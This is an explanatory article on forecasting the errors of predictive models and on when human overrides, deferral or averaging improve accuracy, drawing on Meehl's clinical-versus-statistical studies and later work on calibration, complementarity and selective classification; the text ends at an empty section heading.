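# Predicting when predictive models will make large errors, and what this means for human oversight

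## What it means to predict a model's errors

A predictive model takes facts about a case and returns a forecast, such as the chance that a borrower will default, tomorrow's rainfall, or whether a mole is a melanoma. A model that is usually right can still sometimes be badly wrong, and the people who rely on it would like to know in advance when that will happen. In the standard example, from the psychologist Paul Meehl, a model gives a 90 percent chance that a certain man will go to the cinema on Friday night. An observer then learns that the man has just broken his leg and, as Behavioral Scientist's *Don’t Touch the Computer* retells the story, is in hospital in a cast. The observer should ignore the model's forecast, which stays at 90 percent because the model has no variable for broken legs.

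The case goes back to Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which joined a dispute among psychologists over how to combine what they know about a person. A clinician reads the file, perhaps interviews the patient, and forms a judgment, while the statistical method puts the facts into a formula or a table. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes Meehl's count of 16 to 20 studies that compared the two. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) later reclassified the exception as a tie, because the study contained a statistical mistake, and reported on 136 studies. The formula did clearly better in 64 of them, the two methods did about equally well in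 another 64, and the clinicians did better in 8. In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information the formula had and more.

Meehl thought little of clinicians' forecasts, but with the broken leg he conceded that a person with a worse average record than the formula can still improve on it if he knows something the formula doesn't and that fact nearly settles the outcome. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment*, agreed but warned that clinicians who are free to depart from the formula find too many exceptions, and their harmful corrections outnumber their useful ones. There was earlier evidence for this in one of the studies in Meehl's book, in which fourteen counsellors forecast the first-year grades of 543 college students after interviews of 45 minutes to an hour. According to Pollock's notes, counsellors who knew the formula's prediction tended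 to end up less accurate than the formula alone, though the difference was only of borderline significance. Unlike a broken leg, most of what a counsellor learns in an interview is hard to verify and leaves the outcome in doubt.

### Predictions about predictions

Someone who acts on the broken leg is making a meta-prediction, which is a prediction, made before the outcome is known, of whether or by how much another model (the base model) will be wrong. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses six imaginary self-driving cars to show that models with the same average success can differ in how predictable their failures are. Each car has an average success of 62.5 percent. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, and car B's on fog. Predicting the failures of cars C and D requires both facts, and no simple function of the two captures the failures of cars E and F. A passenger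 with a map can therefore choose to use car A only on straight roads, but nobody has a similar rule for when to use car F.

The same work turns this into a quantity. Choose a family F of predictors that one can afford to build, for instance logistic functions of a single variable, and a scoring rule S that penalises a stated probability by its distance from what happened. Let V record whether the base model succeeded. Its unpredictability is the lowest expected penalty that any predictor p in the family achieves:

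Q = min over p in F of E[ S( p(V | case), V ) ]

Q depends on the family, so car C looks unpredictable to someone who may use only one variable and fairly predictable to someone who may use two. Q also doesn't measure a model's quality. A model that always fails has a Q of zero, since "it will fail" is always right, so one has to weigh predictability together with accuracy.

The meta-prediction can come from a person, from the base model's reported confidence, or from an assessor, a second model that learns from the base model's past successes and failures. An assessor can use facts that the base model never receives, such as how noisy the input is or whether stronger systems failed on the same case.

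These predictions differ considerably in what they require. The observer at the hospital flags a single case, this man on this Friday. But if the town's only cinema closes for a month, the model will be wrong about every regular visitor at once, and the useful warning covers the whole month. Giving that warning requires no knowledge of any individual, but somebody has to notice that conditions have changed, preferably before the errors accumulate.

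Recognising an error once the output is visible is a different skill from predicting it. A dermatologist who sees a photograph next to the model's verdict of "harmless" may recognise that the verdict is wrong, although she could not have predicted that the model would misclassify that photograph. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls predictors "anticipative" if they run before the system does and "reactive" if they also use its output, and considers the reactive task easier. A good record at spotting wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that someone can predict them. Spotting the error in Meehl's case also depends on knowing the output, because if the model had given a 5 percent chance of a cinema visit, news of the broken leg would have supported its forecast.

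One can also predict that an error will be large without predicting its direction. "Large" needs a threshold of size or harm set in advance, since otherwise any miss can be called large afterward. In the broken leg case, we know both that the 90 percent is far off and that it is too high. But when a company is due to publish its results tomorrow, an analyst may have good reason to expect that a model's forecast of the share price will miss widely, and no idea whether the price will be higher or lower than the forecast. She can widen the range around the forecast or hold off from trading, but she can't correct the forecast itself. The distinction disappears for yes-or-no predictions, because knowing that "yes" is wrong means knowing that the answer is "no".

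### Where the errors come from

How predictable an error is depends on its source. Some errors come from chance in the outcome. If a man goes to the cinema on nine Fridays in ten and nothing distinguishes the tenth, the best possible model gives 90 percent every week, and nobody can tell in advance which week he will stay at home. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calculates the lowest expected Brier score for an event with a probability of 70 percent. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Even a forecaster who gives exactly 70 percent has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, where a perfect score would be 0.

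Other errors come from too little data. A model trained on thousands of ordinary moles and four of a rare type is unreliable on the next mole of that type. Such errors can often be predicted from the inputs alone, because the new case is unlike most of the training data.

A model can also make errors because it lacks a variable, such as the broken leg. Grove and Meehl discuss a related difficulty. A patient called Jones belongs to many classes of patient, and the rate of recovery or suicide differs between them, so the probability assigned to him depends on the class chosen. Similarly, learning about the broken leg moves the man from the class of regular cinema-goers to the class of people in casts. His absence from the cinema would count as random error in the model's predictions, but the hospital could have predicted it. Private information, which a human judge has and the model lacks,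 is valuable for this reason, but the advantage may not last. Grove and Meehl point out that one can try adding to the formula whatever data clinicians claim to have used when they beat it. Common factors are easy to add and test, so the judge's lasting advantage probably lies in knowing about rare ones.

The remaining source of error is distribution shift, a change between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Sometimes the inputs change. For example, a melanoma model built on photographs from a clinic's camera may start to receive photographs from patients' phones, which look different even though the moles have not changed. Sometimes the relation between inputs and outcome changes, as when the cinema closes and people with the same ages and habits do something else on Fridays. A program that monitors the inputs can detect the new kind of photograph before any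 diagnosis has proved wrong, but it cannot detect the cinema's closure, because the inputs have not changed. Someone has to learn of the closure another way or wait for the model to make errors.

In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine people and models, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) add that the frequency of the outcome may change, as when a disease becomes more common. They note that shifts, unlike isolated outliers, cause consistent and predictable failures. They also note that a shift may affect only part of the data, so a model's overall accuracy can look good while it fails one group of people.

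### How to score a warning

Suppose a base model makes 1,000 yes-or-no predictions and gets 900 right. Before the outcomes are known, a person or an assessor attaches a warning to 150 of the predictions.

| | Model wrong | Model right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| No warning | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, and a warning flags 150 predictions, including 60 of the errors. The hit rate is the share of errors that the warning flags, here 60 of 100, or 60 percent. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct predictions that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10 percent. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are wrong, here 60 of 150, or 40 percent. Most of the warnings are therefore false, and a person who reversed every flagged prediction would correct 60 errors and introduce 90 new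 ones. Precision falls further when errors are rarer, which is a problem for predicting rare, large errors. If only 10 of the 1,000 predictions were wrong, a warning with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate would flag 6 errors and 99 correct predictions, for a precision of about 6 percent.

Many warnings come as a score rather than a plain yes or no, and the user chooses the threshold at which a score counts as a warning. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The ROC ("receiver operating characteristic") curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random error has a higher warning score than a random correct prediction, with ties counted as half. An area of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an area of 1 means that every error scores above every correct prediction. The plain warning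 in the table has an area of 0.75. The area does not depend on how common errors are, so a warning can have a respectable area and still have only the 6 percent precision just described.

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Events it gives a 90 percent probability, for example, should happen about 90 percent of the time. Calibration does not imply an ability to foresee individual errors, though the two are easy to confuse. If the model in the table had reported 90 percent confidence in each of its 1,000 predictions, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not have helped identify which 100 were wrong.

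For numerical forecasts given as a range, the corresponding measure is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the stated interval. A 90 percent interval should contain about 900 outcomes in 1,000. That can hold over ten years even if the intervals contain almost every outcome in nine of those years and almost none in the other.

### Three ways to combine a person and a model

In a hybrid system, a model and a person both contribute to the prediction or decision. In an override, the person may replace or adjust the model's answer. For example, a judge may detain a defendant whom a risk score would have released. Punzi and colleagues describe this kind of oversight as a rule that takes the input, the model's output and the person's expertise and returns "accept" or "reject". The person makes the meta-prediction in their head, often leaving no record of it.

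In deferral, an automated rule decides whether the model or a person handles each case, and whichever it chooses works alone. For example, a rule might let a melanoma model classify the clear photographs and send the doubtful ones to a dermatologist. This helps only if the rule finds cases on which the model is weak and the dermatologist does better than the model on those cases. If the model does badly on certain photographs because they are blurred, the dermatologist may do just as badly on them.

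Averaging combines both forecasts with fixed weights in every case, so no one has to predict which forecast will be worse. If the person's errors and the model's errors are equally large on average, unrelated to each other and unbiased, the mean of the two forecasts has half the expected squared error of either. But averaging has a limit, which Grove and Meehl point out in reply to clinicians who claim to "use both" methods. If an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts that he will do poorly, the school still has to admit him or turn him away, and it can average the two predictions only if they are given as probabilities.

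All of these arrangements are meant to achieve complementarity, a better result than the person or the model could reach alone. If averaging achieves it, that doesn't show that anyone can tell when the model will fail.

### Being the better forecaster is something else

A person can forecast better than a model on average without knowing which of its forecasts will fail. If a weather model runs one degree too warm in a certain valley, a local forecaster who knows this can subtract a degree and beat the model almost every day of the year. But twice a year a storm arrives early, and the model misses by ten degrees while she misses by nine. Her average is better than the model's, but she gave no warning of either large error. The observer in Meehl's story may be very bad at guessing who goes to the cinema in general, but right about this one man.

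The two abilities overlap when predictions are yes or no. When a forecaster and the model disagree on such a question, exactly one of them is right. If the forecaster has the better overall record, she must be right in more than half of their disagreements, so her disagreement predicts the model's errors with a precision above 50 percent. She may still catch only a small part of those errors, because she can make most of them herself.

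The clinical studies compare averages. A score of 64 to 8 in the formula's favour is a strong reason not to replace the formula with a clinician, but it doesn't show whether clinicians could have picked out the formula's mistakes. Grove and Meehl excluded some comparisons in which clinicians could reserve judgment while the formula had to predict for everybody, reasoning that a forecaster who skips the hard cases looks better than he is. That was sensible for their purpose, but knowing which cases to skip is close to the skill of predicting a model's errors.

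Accuracy figures can leave out the cases a forecaster found doubtful, as they do in an early comparison of statistical and human prediction. In 1928 the sociologist Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois, in which he counted how many of 21 factors were for or against each man. When the count predicted success on parole, it was right 76 percent of the time, compared with 85 and 80 percent for two prison psychiatrists. When it predicted failure, it was right 69 percent of the time, compared with 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. But the psychiatrists had also classed some men as doubtful. Burgess's figures do not show how many, so nobody can check whether these were the men his count got wrong.

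## How much error warnings are worth in theory

A warning helps only if someone acts on it. In the simplest arrangement, the model decides the unflagged cases and a person decides the flagged ones. Whether this raises accuracy depends on the model's error rate e, the warning's hit rate h and false-alarm rate f, and the person's accuracy on two kinds of flagged cases: those the model gets wrong (a1) and those it gets right (a0).

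Flagged errors make up a share e·h of all cases, and the person turns a fraction a1 of them into correct answers. Flagged correct predictions make up a share (1 − e)·f, and the person spoils a fraction 1 − a0 of them. The unflagged cases stay as they were, so

change in accuracy = e·h·a1 − (1 − e)·f·(1 − a0)

Suppose the hit rate is 60 percent, and the person gets 70 percent of the flagged errors right and 90 percent of the flagged correct predictions. In 10,000 cases, this has the following effects:

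| Error rate | False-alarm rate | Errors flagged | Errors corrected | Correct predictions flagged | Errors introduced | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 300 | 210 | 950 | 95 | +115 |
| 5% | 30% | 300 | 210 | 2,850 | 285 | −75 |
| 1% | 10% | 60 | 42 | 990 | 99 | −57 |

With an error rate of 5 percent and a false-alarm rate of 10 percent, accuracy rises by 1.15 percentage points. If the false-alarm rate is 30 percent instead, accuracy falls by 0.75 points, even though the person performs as well as before. Accuracy also falls, by 0.57 points, if the false-alarm rate stays at 10 percent but the model errs in only 1 percent of cases. The same warning and the same person can therefore improve a less accurate model but worsen a more accurate one, because the more accurate model leaves fewer errors to correct and about as many correct answers that the person might wrongly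 change.

The person improves accuracy only if the warning's precision exceeds (1 − a0) / (a1 + 1 − a0), because only then is the person more accurate than the model on the flagged cases. For the person in the table, this break-even precision is 12.5 percent. The three precisions in the table are 24, 9.5 and 5.7 percent, so only the first is high enough. At 24 percent, the model is right on 950 of the 1,250 flagged cases and the person on 1,065. The person's accuracy on unflagged cases doesn't affect the break-even precision.

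Sometimes the person simply flips the model's yes-or-no answer instead of judging the case afresh. A flip is right exactly when the model is wrong, so a1 is 1, a0 is 0, and the break-even precision is one half. To improve accuracy, more than half of such overrides must be right, whatever prompted them. The same test works for a person who judges each case, if we count only the answers they change. In the successful arrangement, with yes-or-no answers, the person changes 305 answers and 210 of the changes are right. With three or more possible answers, the requirement is a little weaker because some overrides replace one wrong answer with another, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

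*Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) gives a version of this for any kind of loss. The gain from overrides is the model's loss minus the override's loss, averaged over all cases, with cases that aren't overridden counted as zero. In the paper's example, pricing software recommends that a petrol station charge $5.10 a gallon, but the manager knows that a nearby station charges $4.80 and sets a cap of $5.00. A cap that is always above the best price can't hurt, because it takes effect only when the software's price is too high, and then it moves the price closer to the best one. But the manager doesn't know the best price. A very high cap almost never takes effect, and a low one also lowers prices that were right.

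### Adjusting a numerical forecast

For numerical forecasts, the question is how far to move the forecast as well as when. Let ε be the outcome minus the forecast, so that a positive ε means the forecast was too low, and suppose that somebody adds d to the forecast. The error becomes ε − d, and its square is ε² − 2εd + d². Averaging over all the forecasts, the adjustments lower the mean squared error only if

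E[εd] > ½·E[d²]

The left side measures how well the adjustments match the errors in direction and size. The right side is a penalty for every adjustment, right or wrong, that grows with the square of the adjustment.

Suppose flagged forecasts are too low by 4 on average. Adding a constant c to each changes their mean squared error by c² − 8c. Adding 10 therefore raises the error by 20, while adding 4 lowers it by 16. Any constant between 0 and 8 lowers it. An adjuster can thus move the forecasts in the right direction and still make them worse by moving them more than twice as far as the average error. Even the best constant adjustment may help little if the errors vary widely. If they have a standard deviation of 20 around their average of 4, adding 4 lowers the mean squared error only from 416 to 400.

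In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) use the same identity to show that any adjustment that correlates positively with the errors, even one that is too large, reduces squared error if it is scaled down enough. The best fraction to apply is E[εd] / E[d²]. For the adjustment of 10, this is 40/100, which gives the ideal adjustment of 4. But finding the fraction requires a record of past adjustments and outcomes. Without one, an adjuster can't know how much of the change to apply.

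### Why size is easier to foresee than direction

Suppose the model predicts the average outcome among all cases with the same inputs, which is the best estimate those inputs allow. Its errors in those cases then average zero. A warner who has only the same inputs cannot tell the cases apart and must adjust them all by the same amount. E[εd] is therefore zero, and any adjustment raises the mean squared error in those cases by the square of the adjustment.

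The spread of the errors, however, can vary between inputs. An analyst can therefore expect a share-price forecast to be far off when a company publishes its results, without knowing whether it will be too high or too low. Forecasts of volatility in financial markets use regularities of this kind.

With yes-or-no outcomes, the spread is no longer free to vary on its own. A model that gives an event a probability of p implicitly expects a squared penalty of p(1 − p). If y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, a little algebra gives

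actual penalty − expected penalty = (y − p)·(1 − 2p)

The right side is the signed error times a number determined by the model's output. Anyone who can predict that the model will do worse than its stated uncertainty implies can also predict the direction of its error, and so correct it. A forecast of 90 percent implies an expected penalty of 0.09. If a warner finds a group of such forecasts in which the penalty averages 0.25, the event must be happening in only 70 percent of those cases, and the right response is to lower the probability to 70 percent. The exception is a forecast of exactly 50 percent, for which the penalty is 0.25 whatever happens.

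Gollakota and colleagues prove when an assessor, a second model, can estimate a base model's loss better than the base model itself can. Their theorem uses multicalibration, which means that a model is calibrated within every subgroup of some chosen family as well as overall. An assessor can beat the base model's own estimate only if the base model violates multicalibration in a way that the assessor's predictions reveal. Conversely, anyone who finds such a violation can build an assessor that beats that estimate, as long as the violation lies away from the 50 percent blind spot. Gollakota and colleagues tested this on data about credit defaults and bank marketing, with six kinds of base model and four kinds of assessor. The assessors' advantage grew with the base model's calibration error. It was negligible for well-calibrated models, which here included logistic regression and random forests,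 and clearer for poorly calibrated ones such as naive Bayes.

A calibrated model can still give useful warnings. If it assigns 95 percent confidence to some answers and 55 percent to others, the latter are more likely to be wrong. Under the theorem, a second model using the same information can add to these warnings only as much as the first model's flaws allow. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) extends the result to selective classifiers, which may decline to answer. How far such a classifier falls short of one that ranks its cases perfectly depends on how well it predicts its own mistakes.

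A person can correct a forecast, rather than merely distrust it, only if they have private information, the model is flawed, or the relation between inputs and outcome has changed. The broken leg is an example of private information. Another example, from Gollakota and colleagues, is a patient history that a hospital has but the developers of an X-ray model did not have. The closure of the town's only cinema changes the relation between inputs and outcome. If none of these conditions holds, moving the model's forecast up or down only adds noise.

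Chen and colleagues reach a similar result for price caps. A good algorithm improves as data accumulate, but a manager's rule of thumb does not. If the algorithm estimates a quantity by averaging n observations with variance σ², its expected squared error is σ²/n. Their condition guarantees a benefit from a cap only if the cap's mean squared error, when the cap is too low, is at most half the algorithm's. With a standard deviation of 10 and 100 observations, the limit is 0.5. With 10,000 observations it is 0.005, which hardly any manager could meet.

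They find exceptions where the algorithm works from contaminated data, assumes the wrong shape of demand curve, or ignores a competitor. To illustrate the last case with invented numbers, suppose a station sells 100 − 2p + q units when it charges p and its competitor charges q. In the past the two prices always moved together, and the software had no data on the competitor's price. It therefore learns that sales are 100 − p and recommends a price of 50. If the competitor now charges 40, the station sells 40 units at the recommended price and takes in 2,000, whereas a manager who matches the competitor sells 60 units and takes in 2,400. More data of the same kind would only increase the software's confidence in its recommendation.

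### What a warning of size alone can buy

Someone who can warn that a forecast is likely to be far off can help people use it better, even without being able to correct it. The simplest use of the warning is to widen the forecast's interval. Suppose a forecast's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 on nine days in ten and 20 on the rest. A fixed interval of plus or minus 10 covers about 90 percent of outcomes overall, but 95 percent on the calm days and only 38 percent on the others. If the forecaster is warned which days are which, an interval of plus or minus 8 on the calm days and 33 on the others covers about 90 percent on both.

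Waiting is often better still if the model will soon have better inputs. When waiting isn't possible, a hedge limits the damage from errors in either direction. For example, an airline that distrusts its forecast of fuel prices can fix the price of part of next year's fuel. A warning can also prompt a second opinion from someone with other information, who may know whether the prediction is too high or too low even if the warner doesn't.

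All of this matters more when errors differ in cost. If 99 errors have a size of 1 and a single one has a size of 20, the single error accounts for 80 percent of the total squared error. An accuracy figure hides this, since it counts all errors alike. Let C1 be the average cost of the model errors that the person corrects, C0 the average cost of the errors that the person introduces, and r the cost of reviewing one case. The value of the warning per case is then

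e·h·a1·C1 − (1 − e)·f·(1 − a0)·C0 − r·[e·h + (1 − e)·f]

In the earlier example of a model with an error rate of 1 percent, the person corrected 42 errors but introduced 99, which lowered accuracy. If each corrected error would have cost 10 and each new one costs 1, the person saves 420 and loses 99, for a net saving of 321. The 1,050 reviews are then worthwhile if each costs less than about 0.31. When all errors cost 1, even the successful arrangement from the table is worthwhile only if a review costs less than 0.092. Even when some errors are very costly, a warning can catch 60 percent of a model's errors and still miss most of the loss, if the errors it catches are the less costly ones.

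The classic treatment of this trade-off comes from pattern recognition, where a machine might either read a smudged letter or leave it for a clerk. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), Chow described the best rule for deciding when such a machine should decline to answer. As Dalitz writes it in *kNN Confidence and Rejection*, the machine declines if every possible answer has a probability below 1 − t, where t is a chosen threshold. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* states the rule in terms of costs, so that the machine declines whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds the cost of declining. If a wrong answer costs $1 and the clerk's time costs $0.10, the machine should answer only when its most likely answer has a probability of at least 90 percent.

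This rule accounts for a person's time, but for human oversight it must also account for the person's errors and how they vary from case to case. Suppose an error counts as a loss of 1 and a clerk's time as a loss of 0.1. The machine is 80 percent sure of its answer, and the clerk is right 85 percent of the time on such letters. Passing the letter on has an expected loss of 0.25, made up of 0.1 for the clerk's time and 0.15 for the clerk's errors, while the machine's own answer has an expected loss of 0.2. The machine should therefore keep the case, even though it is well below the 90 percent confidence that the original rule requires. Because people are better at some cases than others, this comparison can change from case to case, and learned deferral is an attempt to estimate it from past data.

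The other problem is that Chow assumed the probabilities were known. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that his rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If a machine assigns a probability of 95 percent to its answers for a certain letter but only 80 percent of them are right, the single threshold of 90 percent accepts them all. A stricter threshold for that letter would reject some of them.

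### When a person and a model beat either alone

Complementarity means that the person and the model together do better than either does alone. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, work out when this can happen. They divide the cases into types, and within each type the person and the model each have a constant loss. The combined loss for each type is a weighted average of the two, with weight w on the person's loss and 1 − w on the model's.

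In their example, a doctor grades the severity of a disease with the help of an algorithm. The doctor is off by 0.75 grades on average and the algorithm by 0.5. There are two equally common types of patient.

| | Doctor's loss, types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's loss, types 1 and 2 | Weight on doctor, types 1 and 2 | Average combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relying on the worse judge | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
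| Relying on the better judge | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Same reliance, losses further apart | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

A doctor who trusts herself over an algorithm on the wrong patients does worse than either would alone. If she more often trusts whichever of the two is more accurate for the patient, the loss falls to 0.53, which is still higher than the algorithm's. Together they beat the algorithm only if they also fail on different patients more often.

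The general condition follows from a short calculation. Let g be the algorithm's loss minus the person's on a given type of case, and let A and H be their average losses, with the algorithm better on average. Then

improvement on the algorithm = Cov(w, g) − (H − A)·E[w]

The covariance is large when the person takes over on the cases where the algorithm does badly compared with the person. The last term is the loss from relying on the weaker judge at all. In the middle row of the table, the covariance is 0.100 and the loss is 0.125, so the pair does worse than the stronger judge alone by 0.025. In the bottom row, the covariance rises to 0.175 and the pair does better by 0.05.

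Complementarity is therefore impossible if one judge is at least as good as the other on every type of case, or if the weight never changes. Averaging with fixed weights can halve the squared error because opposite errors cancel in a single case, but Donahue and colleagues rule out this gain by assuming that, within each type, the combined loss is never lower than the better judge's. Their assumption is right for overrides and deferral, where somebody picks one answer or the other.

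The two judges may find the same cases hard. In another example, both do worse on the first type of patient, and the pair still reaches 0.45, because the result depends on the difference between the judges. Whenever a pair of this kind achieves complementarity, the average loss falls, but at least one type of case does no better than it would have done with the person alone. In the bottom row of the table, the loss on patients of the second type rises from 0.35 with the doctor alone to 0.46 with the algorithm's help.

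### Why confidence is not enough

The weights in these examples came from nowhere. In practice, somebody has to work out which judge to trust on which case, and the obvious method is to go by confidence. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that this can fail badly even if both judges are perfectly calibrated. Here is a small example of the problem, with 100 invented patients for whom a doctor and a model each give a probability of illness:

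| Patients | Doctor's probability | Model's probability | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80% | 80% | All ill |
| 15 | 80% | 40% | All healthy |
| 15 | 40% | 80% | All healthy |
| 10 | 40% | 40% | All ill |

The doctor and the model are both calibrated. The doctor gives 75 patients an 80 percent chance of being ill, and 60 of them are. The doctor gives the other 25 a 40 percent chance, and 10 of them are ill. The model's figures are the same. Each gets 75 patients right when working alone. But if they follow whichever is more confident, they declare all 30 disputed patients ill and get only 60 of the 100 patients right. Averaging the two probabilities gives the disputed patients a 60 percent chance of being ill and has the same result.

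The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns two judges' calibrated probabilities into a yes or no. Unless the rule in effect always follows the same judge, it does worse than both judges in some settings. This is because calibration describes each judge separately, while a good rule depends on what happens when they disagree. A record of past cases would provide that information. For the patients in the table, it would show that the disputed patients are always healthy, and anyone who used it could get at least 90 right.

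Peng and colleagues allow one exception, which is when a calibrated judge is completely certain. No fact about the other judge can then change the answer, so it is safe to follow the certain one. A calibrated person who overrides the model only when completely certain can therefore do no harm, and Meehl's broken leg is close to such a case. But the theorem does not guarantee this for a person who is 95 percent sure, because 95 percent may be too high in the very cases where that person disagrees with the model.

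### Errors that differ, and cases that look alike

A statistical procedure can learn from such records. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories, such as bear and oven, and stated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same photographs. After learning from photographs with known labels, the procedure combined the answers in pairs. Confidence correlated at about 0.7 between two people or two networks, but only about 0.4 between a person and a network.

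The lower correlation makes the mixed pair valuable. In their model, two equally good judges whose noise has a correlation of ρ provide a signal √(2 / (1 + ρ)) times as strong as one judge's, which is about 8 percent stronger at a correlation of 0.7 and 20 percent stronger at 0.4. A network that is somewhat worse than a person can therefore be a better partner than a second person. But the mixed pair performed best only in a fairly narrow band where the person and the network had similar accuracy. A person paired with AlexNet, the weakest network, did not always beat two people.

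Steyvers and colleagues define complementarity as a mixed pair, one person and one network, beating both a pair of people and a pair of networks. In their model, this is at least as demanding as beating a single person and a single network. Stated confidence also helped. On the noisiest photographs, mixed pairs were right 63.6 percent of the time when the procedure had only their answers, and 74.8 percent when it also had both sides' confidence and could correct for errors typical of each category. But the people in this experiment didn't oversee the networks or decide whether to trust them, so the result shows how much information there is to combine but not whether a person could combine it.

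A person can also complement a model by seeing differences it misses, even if the person is worse than the model everywhere it discriminates well. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) look for groups of cases that are indistinguishable to a class of algorithms, meaning that no algorithm in the class makes predictions that vary noticeably with the outcome within the group. They then test whether the person's predictions do. If the covariance between the person's predictions and the outcomes is c, a simple formula based on those predictions beats every algorithm in the class by at least 4c² in squared error within that group, minus a small allowance for groups that are only nearly indistinguishable.

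For example, suppose 100 patients look the same to every algorithm and half of them are ill. An algorithm can do no better than predict a 50 percent chance of illness for each, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A doctor who picks out 35 of the 50 ill patients and wrongly picks 15 of the healthy ones has a covariance of 0.10 with the outcome, and adding the doctor's picks to the prediction lowers the error to 0.21. The test needs no assumption about where the doctor's knowledge comes from, but it does need past outcomes. It also applies only while new cases resemble the old ones, which seriously limits its use for predicting errors that follow a distribution shift.

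Alur and colleagues applied the test to eight leading algorithms that detect a collapsed lung in chest X-rays. Across all 500 test images, three radiologists did about as well as the algorithms. But in a group of 148 images (29.6 percent), every algorithm answered "collapsed", while the radiologists could partly tell healthy lungs from collapsed ones. The first radiologist recognised 84.0 percent of the collapsed lungs in this group and 42.9 percent of the healthy ones. The correct labels came from a vote among five other radiologists, which may favour human readers somewhat.

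The improvement in this group is a higher correlation with the correct labels, which does not necessarily mean higher accuracy. The published percentages fit a group of 106 collapsed lungs and 42 healthy ones. The algorithms labeled every image "collapsed", so they were right for 106 images. By the same arithmetic, the three radiologists were right for 107, 97 and 107. Letting a radiologist decide the whole group would therefore have gained one correct diagnosis at best and lost nine at worst. Overriding the algorithms improves accuracy only if the radiologist is right in more than half of the disagreements. The first radiologist was right in 18 of 35, and the second in only 20 of 49. The radiologists' opinions are more useful for estimating the probability of a collapsed lung. When the first radiologist disagrees with the algorithms, that probability falls from 72 percent to 49 percent,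 which leaves the diagnosis open but could justify another examination.

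## Tests of algorithms that flag single predictions

An algorithm that flags doubtful predictions has to rank the base model's errors above its correct answers. The algorithms that take the least compute use only the base model's own output. Others compare several models, or train an assessor on the base model's past successes and failures. Most tests use tasks with right and wrong answers, such as naming the object in a photograph. Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025), in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don’t Know*, note that researchers have paid little attention to the same problem for numerical forecasts. This is a serious gap in the study of large errors, because every error on a right-or-wrong task has the same size.

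### The model's own confidence

An image classifier computes a score z for each class it knows, and a formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

If "bear" has a score of 4, "dog" 2 and "oven" 1, the probabilities are about 84, 11 and 4 percent. The highest, called the top-class probability, serves as the model's confidence. The system flags the prediction if this confidence is below a threshold.

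Ruggieri and Pugnana describe two ways to choose the threshold. Developers can fix the share of cases that the model must answer and minimize the error rate among those answers, or they can fix the highest acceptable error rate and have the model answer as many cases as possible. Either way, they should set the threshold using cases that the model was not trained on, because its confidence on training cases is a poor guide to its confidence on new ones. To flag one case in ten, for example, they can run the model on 1,000 cases from outside the training data and use the 100th-lowest confidence as the threshold.

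Low confidence is a natural sign of ambiguity, as when a blurred animal could be a bear or a dog. It is a less reliable sign of novelty, because a model can give one class a high score even when the image is unlike anything in the training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2021) shows an unusual shirt that a neural network misclassified with 94 percent confidence, though the training data had hardly any shirts like it. For such cases, an algorithm can measure how far an input lies from the training data, without using the model's output. Ruggieri and Pugnana cite a medical system that withholds its predictions for patients younger than those in its training data.

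Recalibration doesn't solve this problem. Suppose developers correct an overconfident model by lowering every stated 90 percent to 80 and every 80 to 70. The stated probabilities are now closer to how often the model is right, but the same predictions still rank lowest. As Lahoti and colleagues point out, any correction of this kind leaves the ranking unchanged, and therefore also the area under the ROC curve.

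An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task from different random starts or on different samples of the data. Comparing their predictions provides information that a single model's confidence does not. The models tend to agree where training data are plentiful, but they extrapolate differently where data are sparse. Suppose that five models each give a photograph a 59 percent chance of showing a bear. For another photograph, three models give 95 percent and two give 5 percent, which also averages 59 percent. The models disagree only about the second photograph, and more training data would probably help there.

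### Tests on clean and altered photographs

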